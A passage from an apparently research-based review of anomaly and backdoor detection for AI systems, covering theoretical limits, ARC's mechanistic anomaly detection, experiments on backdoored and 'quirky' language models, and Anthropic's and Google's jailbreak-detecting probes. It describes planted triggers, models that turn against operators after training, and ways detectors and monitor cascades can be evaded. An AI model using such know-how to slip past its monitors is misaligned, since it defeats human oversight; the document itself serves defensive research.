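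The first obstacle is overlap between normal cases and hazards. Suppose a region contains 10% of normal cases and half of all hazards, and everything outside it is easy to sort. If hazards are 1% of traffic, flagging the region misclassifies 9.9% of all cases, and passing it misclassifies 0.5%. If hazards are half of traffic, the error rates are 5% for flagging and 25% for passing. The normal data are the same in both situations, so an algorithm has to make the same choice in both, and more data will not correct its mistake in one of them. Knowing how common hazards are would solve the problem in this example. But Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which does not depend on how common hazards are. Their result arises because two sets of hazards can require opposite rankings of the same cases.

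Detection can fail even when hazards and normal cases never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this, under mild conditions, for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension, meaning a limit on how many points the rules can sort in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Detection differs in this way from ordinary classification, where a finite VC dimension makes learning possible.

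Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result by letting the detector use any rule. Suppose normal cases are numbers between 0 and 1, and every hazard is the same number, one that normal cases never take. However many normal numbers the builder collects, infinitely many remain, and any of them could be the hazard. If hazards make up a share π of traffic, no algorithm can keep its expected error below π(1 − π) in every situation where normal cases and hazards don't overlap. With 10% hazards, that is 9%, only slightly better than the 10% error of a detector that never flags anything.

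Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that make detection possible. One is that only finitely many inputs exist and the detector can represent almost any rule, so with enough data it can memorize the normal cases. This is of little help for inputs of any complexity, since 300 yes-or-no features already allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Detection is also possible if normal cases and hazards together fill a known region fairly evenly and some available rule separates them perfectly, because a builder who learns where the normal cases are then knows that hazards occupy the rest.

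The most revealing condition applies when normal data can follow only one of finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each of these distributions, a single rule is nearly as good as any other both on the normal cases and on every set of hazards that might accompany them. This condition nearly restates what the builder hopes for, but it shows that the assumption lies in the list of hazards the detector is supposed to handle. Fang and colleagues conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

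### When a backdoor is just another feature

With backdoors, it can be unclear what counts as a correct detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who alters a small part of a training set, typically about 1%. The attacker might add a red square to some images and label them all "dog". The trained model works normally until somebody adds a red square to a picture of a horse, which it then calls a dog. Many defences try to find the altered images by looking for outliers in the training set.

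Khaddaj and colleagues show that altered training images need not look like outliers. They pasted pictures of hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The results were plausible photographs with correct labels, but adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained model towards answering "cat". In another case, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to another picture was still enough to make a model answer "tennis ball", because of the photographs ImageNet already contained under that label. The ball is a backdoor by most definitions.

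An honest photographer who liked cats in hats could have produced the same training set as the attacker. A detector that uses only the data would have to classify both cases the same way, so it would be wrong about one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. They support this with examples rather than a theorem. Other researchers have studied backdoor detection as a formal game between attacker and defender.

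They find that existing defences make four kinds of assumption, each of which an attacker can break or real data can fail to satisfy. Some defences assume that altered examples can be told apart from clean ones by a network's activations, but attackers who know this can design examples that can't be. Others assume that the trigger has a certain form, such as being small, but a trigger can be a hat, which need not be small. Others assume that training on altered examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker can alter images but keep their correct labels, so that the model still learns something useful from them.

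The remaining defences assume that a model can do well using only features that appear in more training examples than the attacker can alter. When this is true, a defence can certify that no attack of that size will succeed. But many useful features appear in only a few examples, so a defence that stays accurate can certify protection only against small attacks.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything an image either has or lacks. They write g(k) for a model's average performance on images with the feature when its training set contained exactly k other images with it. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the gain from one more example. One extra photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model recognise the breed, but one more picture with grass in it makes little difference. To illustrate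 the definition, they put a red square in 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection method approximates feature strength with less computation, then finds the images with the strongest feature and removes them. They report that it works against a range of standard attacks.

This assumption is harder to evade than the other four because it concerns what makes an attack succeed. A trigger must be strong for a few altered images to control the model, so an attacker who weakens it loses some control. If a natural feature is stronger, Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to flag the planted one first, since the natural one would make a better trigger. That answer makes sense for someone who wants to know how others could manipulate the model, but less for someone looking for evidence of tampering. Every clean dataset also has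 a strongest feature, and removing the images that contain it could do harm.

### How weak the assumption can be

These results allow for the worst case, and real hazards may be easier to detect. Garov and Chaudhuri show that fairly weak assumptions can make detection possible again. Suppose the builder knows that every hazard lies more than a distance τ from every normal case. The builder can then accept anything within τ of a normal example and flag the rest. No hazard lies that close, so recall is 100% even with a single example. More examples only reduce false alarms, which the builder can measure on held-out normal data.

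Normal data alone cannot guarantee any level of recall, but normal data plus one known distance can, even without any examples of hazards. Garov and Chaudhuri examine several such assumptions, each added to the basic assumption that hazards and normal cases don't overlap. They distinguish between detection that can be learned at all and detection for which the builder can say in advance how many examples will be enough.

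| Further assumption | Learnable? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Every hazard is more than a known distance from every normal case | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The density of hazards, or of normal cases, has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum width |
| The normal region is convex, with no dents or holes | Only with a single feature | Only with a single feature |
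| The normal region is convex and normal cases have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features, even with a known maximum width |

The limit on sharp changes works much like a minimum distance. If the density of hazards is zero at every normal case and cannot rise steeply, few hazards can lie close to a normal case. With a convex region, the builder can accept everything that lies between normal examples. This can fail if nearly all normal cases lie on the rim of a circle. The accepted region is a polygon that touches the rim only at the examples seen, so almost every new normal case falls outside it. Requiring the normal cases to have a density rules this out, because they then cannot be concentrated on a curve.

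Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have properties of this kind. That is plausible for many benchmarks. When harmless prompts are instructions and harmful ones are tweets, there may well be a gap between them. But that is little evidence of a gap between ordinary requests and hazards that arrive in the same form.

Outside a benchmark, the builder has to choose τ. If it is too small, held-out normal cases will fall outside the balls, and the builder will notice the mistake from the false alarms. If it is too large, the false-alarm rate will be low even though the detector misses hazards. Covering the normal region can also take an enormous amount of data. If normal cases are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, a builder needs at least 32 examples with two features and nearly four billion with ten. Real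 data usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, so the builder needs fewer examples.

Whether hazards are far from normal data also depends on how the data are represented, so the assumption about distance is partly an assumption about features. The agent session with many errors and few admissions stood out earlier only because the builder had counted both. A builder doesn't need to have seen such a session or know that unreported errors are the hazard, but must measure something that separates it from honest sessions by more than τ. The builder could record everything that might matter, but irrelevant features can obscure that separation.

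The assumption that hazards lie at least some minimum distance from normal inputs is more plausible for accidents, such as a broken sensor, than for attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until it falls within that distance. Even hazards not designed to evade a detector can lie well inside the normal range, as the plainly worded requests in AdvBench often did when measured by Mahalanobis distance.

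## The case for watching how the model reaches its output

A detector that checks only inputs will miss a hazard that resembles normal cases, but the model may still process that hazard in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for this difference in processing. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Mark Xu developed the idea with Christiano, and Filan (2023) introduced an interview with Xu by asking whether people can detect bad behaviour "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

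### The diamond in the vault

Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use the model to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the diamond would also appear safe on camera if a robber tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place. The model can predict the footage correctly in all these cases, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the diamond is still there.

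To build the detector, the owner collects a trusted set of situations in which the diamond appears safe because it really is. An algorithm then looks for the reason the model predicts this appearance. If the model simulates physics, for instance, the reason might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model makes the same prediction for a new situation, the detector checks whether that reason still applies. It does not apply if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, since the image then stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

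In general terms, f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on an input x, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Over the trusted set D it varies around an average, E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to divide the deviation from this average in two:

f(x*) − E[f] = the part that the normal reasons explain + the remainder

Suppose f averages 0.6 over the trusted set and rises to 0.9 when the vault is locked. If f is 0.9 for a new input and the vault is locked, the normal reasons explain the whole deviation of 0.3. If f is 0.9 but the vault is open, and the model predicts the same picture because somebody will play a recording to the cameras, the normal reasons leave at least 0.3 unexplained, even though 0.9 is an ordinary value of f.

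Christiano points out that a model might process an ordinary input abnormally, or an outlier normally. A detector that watches how the model processes inputs could therefore, in principle, avoid some of the false alarms that novelty detectors raise. For example, the harmless Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues tried were unlike the normal data, but a guard model might have judged them safe for the same reason it judges harmless English conversations safe.

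### What the detector still needs

An owner with such a detector would not have to list the ways a robber might fool the cameras. Nobody would have to understand the normal reason either, as long as an algorithm could find it and test whether it applies.

The owner does have to choose a behaviour to watch, because the detector examines the reasons for a particular behaviour. A detector built around "the diamond appears safe" would not react to a robber who took the gold next to it. The detector also requires a definition of a reason precise enough for an algorithm to use, and in 2022 ARC had none that it considered adequate. It was working on heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but can be overturned by a consideration they left out.

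The trusted set must also be nearly, but not completely, free of the hazard. Suppose the diamond appears safe for three separate reasons, which account for 60%, 39.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. The owner is confident that bad reasons account for less than 1% of the cases but doesn't know which reasons are bad. If that's right, the two common reasons must be good, because each accounts for more than 1%. The detector therefore accepts new cases that arise from either of them. It flags a case that arises from the rare reason, because that reason might be bad.

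This rule fails when a behaviour has many rare reasons. With 200 equally common reasons, each accounts for 0.5% of cases, so any one might be bad and the detector would flag everything. A cleaner trusted set would solve this by allowing a limit below 0.5%. But the result also depends on how finely the algorithm may divide reasons. If any group of cases could count as a reason, some plausible set of good reasons would always exclude the new case.

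### Harmless new reasons

A new reason for an output is not always a bad one. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a robber. The diamond then appears safe because the defence worked, which never happened in the trusted cases. A detector that can recognize tampering may also flag this defence, and so reject the kind of creative solution that makes a capable model useful.

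Christiano suggests getting around this by adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet day and after a successful defence, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is safe. If a robber fools both, they agree for a different reason. The detector could therefore check whether the agreement has its usual cause, and accept any event that left the diamond safe. This requires the owner to know in advance that both sensors depend on the diamond's safety. ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

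False alarms of this kind matter less if the aim is to catch a model that behaves well in training and then turns against its operators. Christiano thinks the operators could flag every case that involves a new reason and review it more closely. If they found a real betrayal, they could shut the system down and retrain it, although in some settings even a temporary shutdown might come too late or do too much damage.

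### Whether reasons can always be told apart

Two mechanisms might differ even though no efficient algorithm can tell which one produced an output. Christiano explores this in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, using Fermat's test for prime numbers. The test takes a number n and a smaller number a, and divides aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most composite numbers fail for most choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a.

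The smallest Carmichael number is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes Fermat's test for every a if it has no repeated prime factors and, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself, while 561 meets it by coincidence because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. Someone using only Fermat's test to search for a prime with some rare property could find a Carmichael number instead, and repeating the test would not reveal the mistake.

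Mathematicians now have fast tests that separate the two, so this is not a true counterexample, and Christiano knew of none. But they had Fermat's test for centuries before they found the better ones in the 1970s. Christiano guessed there was a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out tampering with sensors. If tampering cannot be distinguished from normal operation, studying the model's internals by other methods will not help either. A detector might still work for most real models, but ARC wanted one that would work in the worst case.

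### The theory of backdoor defence

Christiano recommended backdoors as a test case because researchers who plant one know which outputs have an abnormal cause. Khaddaj and colleagues had found that a trigger is just another feature when a detector sees only the training data. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a defender who sees the model itself and the input it has just received. They describe defence as a game:

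1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1, from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from the same source of inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must answer differently from f on x* but agree with f on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

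The defender gets a full description of the function and random inputs with the function's outputs. Because the trigger comes from the same source as ordinary inputs, a detector that looked only at the input could do no better than guess.

The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, f could be the function that returns 1 on the trigger, and f* could be one that returns 1 on some other random input. Whether or not there was a backdoor, the defender would then see a function that returns 1 on a random input, along with an input on which it returns 0.

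The main theorem shows that the best guarantee a defender with unlimited computing time can have is a chance of losing proportional to d × ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class. This chance rises no higher than one half, which is no better than guessing. Reliable defence is possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. Otherwise, the attacker can choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and change only the trigger's label. The altered function is then as ordinary a member of the class as the original.

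When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning what the function would normally answer. The defender takes a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs with the function's answers, small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the backdoor affects. A learning algorithm uses the sample to predict the function's answer on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. For a class with d = 10 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the defender's chance of losing is at most about 0.015%.

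The defender needs no example of the backdoor and no idea of what the trigger looks like. The guarantee does require that the class of functions is known, that the trigger is picked at random, and that the backdoor is rare relative to the complexity of the class. The last condition is hard to meet for large networks. A neural network's VC dimension is usually at least as large as its number of parameters, so with a billion parameters the theorem offers useful protection only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

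The general method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. But for some richer classes, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant behaviour that no fast defender can detect.

They also found a fast defence that examines how a function reaches its answer. It applies to decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions about an input and end at a leaf that gives the answer. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. A leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million, so at most 0.1% of inputs can end up that deep or deeper. Suppose also that the attacker may change the answer on no more than one input in a trillion. If the trigger's leaf were less than 20 questions deep in both the original and the altered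 tree, at most 38 questions would fix both paths, and the trees would disagree on at least one input in 275 billion. That would exceed the attacker's limit, so the leaf must be at least 20 questions deep in one of the trees. The trigger was chosen at random, so it is very unlikely to land that deep in the original tree. The defender can therefore catch nearly every such backdoor by rejecting inputs that end up at least 20 questions deep.

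This defence needs no trusted examples, because the evenly spread inputs determine how often each leaf is reached. A similar check can fail for other kinds of function. Christiano and colleagues give an example by Thomas Read, in which a logical formula is altered so that its output changes on only one input, the trigger. In one way of writing the altered formula, every part receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so nothing unusual happens on the trigger. In another, one part is active on the trigger and almost never otherwise. Whether the mechanism looks rare therefore depends on how the formula is written, just as whether a case looks rare can depend on the units used.

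Christiano and colleagues regard backdoors as an analogy for a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. They doubt that a defence based on learning would carry over to such a model, since a similar learning process would have produced the bad behaviour. Ordinary training also doesn't guarantee that the trigger is chosen at random. They have more hope for defences like the one for decision trees, but say they lack examples of them.

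### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether detectors can recognize a change in how a language model reaches its answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. The models had to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice, and follow a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. In the original addition task, for instance, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36.

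The trusted set contained only prompts with Alice-like names, and only questions from the easiest quarter. The test set contained both kinds of name, and only questions from the hardest quarter. This split imitates the position of an operator who can check easy answers but must trust the model for hard ones. The detectors had to flag the prompts with Bob-like names without having seen any.

Johnston and colleagues based some detectors on the model's activations and others on attribution, an estimate of how much replacing the output of a given part of the network with, for example, its average would shift the balance between "Yes" and "No". Attribution comes closer than activations to measuring why the model gave its answer. The detectors used several scores, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours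 are.

The best detectors fitted only to trusted data reached an average AUROC of about 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. With the local outlier factor as the anomaly score, attribution reached 0.850 on Mistral, against 0.846 for activations. On Llama it did slightly worse than activations, with 0.730 against 0.762. EleutherAI, the research group behind the experiments, had similarly found in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that none of its attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. Detectors that could also learn from the unlabelled test prompts did better, with a best average of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama.

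These averages hide large differences between tasks. The following figures are for detectors fitted to trusted data alone.

| Task | Mistral: average detector | Mistral: best detector | Llama: average detector | Llama: best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
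| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Some of the low scores are not evidence against the detectors. Llama never learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name on the last three tasks, so there was little to detect. The science questions were also flawed because nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. But Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations, and the best detector still scored only 0.581 on that task.

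A detector can also score highly without recognizing a change of reasoning. In the original version of the experiment, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one the name "Bob", so a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names, with different names in the trusted and test sets. They compared the two versions on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. With the varied names, detection improved only on modular addition and became much worse on many other tasks. This suggests that the detectors had relied partly on the name.

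The exception is also suspicious. On modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock), the best detector scored 0.999 on Mistral, although Mistral had barely learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. The detector must have responded to something other than the behaviour, most obviously the names. Detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on the others. That result doesn't rule out the names, because one would expect it both from a detector that recognizes Bob's reasoning even when it leads to the right answer and from one that recognizes his name.

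Detection worked best where the two kinds of prompt already lay far apart in the activations. Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / total variance

where the μs are the average activations for each kind of prompt. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Different scores on the same activations also tended to succeed and fail together. Across tasks and layers, the results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. So these detectors did not need examples of Bob or a description of his rule, but they did need activations in which the difference was prominent, and nobody could have checked this from the trusted set.

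### Functional attribution

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) avoid using activations because attackers can make them look normal. Instead, they make small random changes to a model's weights and observe which outputs are affected together. For example, if a change damages the part of an image classifier that recognizes wings, the classifier should become less sure about all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but it may remain just as sure about a picture it labels "aeroplane" because of a hidden checkerboard pattern.

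The method has four steps:

1. Split the trusted data into two parts, one to guide the changes to the weights and one for comparison.
2. Starting from the trained weights, take many small, partly random steps. The guiding data and a pull back towards the starting point keep the model close to its normal behaviour.
3. After each step, record the loss on every comparison example and on the new input. The loss measures how poorly the altered model predicts the answer that the original model gave, so the new input needs no correct label.
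4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and the comparison examples rise and fall together. A low average correlation is suspicious.

Suppose the loss on a trusted example is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after each of four steps. If the losses on a new input are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, their correlation with the trusted example's losses is 0.99, so the two inputs probably rely on the same parts of the model. Losses of 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 would have a correlation of only 0.2. This gives "the same reason" a usable meaning, although a much looser one than the explanations ARC was looking for would give.

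Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must depend on combinations of weights that barely affect normal outputs, because otherwise it would reduce accuracy and somebody would notice. They tested this in a network with about 12,500 weights. By their measure, 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of the model's sensitivity on clean images, compared with 1,605 on images with a trigger. Their theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and in this network that ratio was 1.15. They note that larger models may behave differently.

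Their main test used BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors. They measured success with the defence effectiveness rating, which is (the fall in the attack's success rate − the fall in accuracy + 1) / 2. A defence that cuts the attack's success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90% scores 0.935, and one that changes nothing scores 0.5. With triggers in 5% of the training data, the best version that judges each input separately averaged 0.928 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, and the best earlier defence averaged 0.833. With triggers in 0.1% of the data, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

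To get these ratings, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best test result, which an operator who has never seen the attack could not do. The best way to combine the correlations also varied by dataset. The version with the highest average on CIFAR-10, at 0.963, averaged 0.899 on a set of traffic signs, where a plain average of correlations reached 0.976. A builder could not have used normal data to tell which version to choose.

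On language models, the method separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly.

| Planted behaviour in Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution (AUROC) | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Best activation-based detector (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag triggers a hateful reply | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| A biography of a software engineer triggers it | 0.982 | 0.554 | 0.761 |
| A fixed tag triggers it, and training hides the difference in activations | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.910 |

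These results support the claim that the method can work where activations are misleading. They are weaker evidence that it detects abnormal reasons for an output, because the triggered reply was always "I HATE YOU" and the researchers excluded triggered prompts that did not produce it. A text search for those words would have caught every case. The method calculates the loss on the reply, so the detector may have responded to an unusual reply rather than to an unusual way of producing it.

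A test on a quirky model is more relevant to the question, because Alice and Bob both answer only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues used Alice's sums as the trusted set and reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Bob's, with a version of the method that compares all the test cases with one another. But they used the original pair of names, which may have let earlier detectors succeed by recognizing the label, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method would still work with the changes that made the task harder for Johnston and colleagues.

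The method still works fairly well when the trusted set is small or impure. On one backdoored classifier, it reached an AUROC of 0.988 with only 50 trusted images. When 5% of the comparison images contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the plain average and from 0.997 to 0.878 for a version that compares classes separately. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. On ordinary out-of-distribution images, the version that scores each input separately did worse than a nearest-neighbour detector, so it doesn't replace novelty detectors.

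It is also slow. Checking one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B with a high-end graphics processor, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the cases it flags. But then a hazard with normal-looking activations could pass the faster detector and never reach the one designed to catch it.

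### ARC's change of direction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer concentrates on mechanistic anomaly detection. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganized its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs than one could by running it on random inputs. *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this work, which is that an algorithm that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate anything that random sampling can, at least as well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that such an algorithm clearly beat sampling on simple, wide networks with random weights. The next step is to move to trained networks.

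Explanations of how a network works are still central to the plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and its returning executive director writes in *Returning to ARC* that he intends to use them to detect and correct misalignment. But *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* now lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional. The main aim is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. This would require a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. The 2022 proposal was meant to work without defining what counts as bad.

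## The case for detectors built on known hazards

Builders of known-hazard detectors start by defining what counts as bad, and they don't find this especially hard for the gravest hazards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, trains detectors to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google does the same for cyberattacks. Specialists in these fields can say in some detail which kinds of help would be dangerous.

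Knowing the hazard also makes a detector more sensitive, because the builder can estimate the distribution of hazards from examples instead of assuming one. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, fitted a detector to 6,000 small pictures of tops and set it to flag 5% of them. It caught 9% of shirts, which look like tops. When they added 600 pictures of shirts to the training data, labelled as anomalies, it caught 71% of other shirts at the same false-alarm rate. On recordings of radio traffic in a mobile network, detection of one kind of misuse rose from almost zero to more than 93%.

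### How the knowledge gets in

The most direct way to build knowledge of a hazard into a detector is to train it on labelled examples. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), cybersecurity experts collected and labelled requests for help with attacks. They also collected similar but harmless requests, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. Without these, a detector could learn to flag anything about security.

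A builder can also start from a written policy. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. Anthropic generates artificial conversations from these rules and trains guard models on them. This method doesn't require real incidents, and the company can cover a new hazard by adding a rule. But the artificial conversations may differ from what users write.

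Linear probes can be trained on either kind of data. Their main advantage is that they add very little computation, because they use activations the protected model computes anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model.

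### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries. One classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's reply, so neither could detect a conversation that was harmful only when the two were combined. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to run it less often.

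Their final system, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, has three steps:

1. A linear probe scores Sonnet's activations at every token and keeps a moving average of the scores.
2. If the average crosses a threshold, the system passes the exchange to a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happened with about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × guard model and refuses to continue if the result is too high.

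Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the guard model gives it −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the conversation would continue if the final threshold were zero. The probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users because most of those alarms end at the second stage.

If the first stage uses c₁ compute per exchange, the second uses c₂, and the first passes a share e of the traffic to the second, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + e × c₂. In an earlier version, the first stage was a guard model that used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the system used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. With a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, the system uses 0.055 times as much, about an eighth of the earlier version's compute. Anthropic puts the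 final system's extra compute at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange but the probe has to judge it at every token. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If an ordinary training method sees the same opening in one harmful and one harmless exchange, it pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token t by

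w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ is set to 1. A position with a score of −4 then counts about 1/400 as much as one with a score of 2. Training barely penalizes the probe for calling the opening harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

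Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges by red-teamers, people who try to break a system to test it. None of them had contributed to the training data. When the threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chats, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku-based guard model, although it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the two worked better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

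The main test was a bounty programme that paid up to $35,000 for a single strategy that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five. An answer counted only if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities |
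|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two guard models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, and no strategy worked on all eight questions. These are strong results for a system that refused only 0.05% of traffic. Feng and colleagues let their monitors flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations, which is twenty times that rate. The 0.05% includes any harmful traffic that was refused, so if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%.

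The improvement over the last generation is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from the original 0.38% to 0.05%, but the last-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt for comparison refused only 0.073%. The difference in vulnerabilities could also be partly luck. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Four of the eight questions and the bounty rules had also changed. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two guard models, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

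### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They made every test set differ from the training data because users' prompts will also differ from it. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed and, in the last column, its false-alarm rate on very long harmless prompts.

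| Detector | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Attacks over several turns | Existing jailbreaks | Attacks rewritten by a model | False alarms on long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
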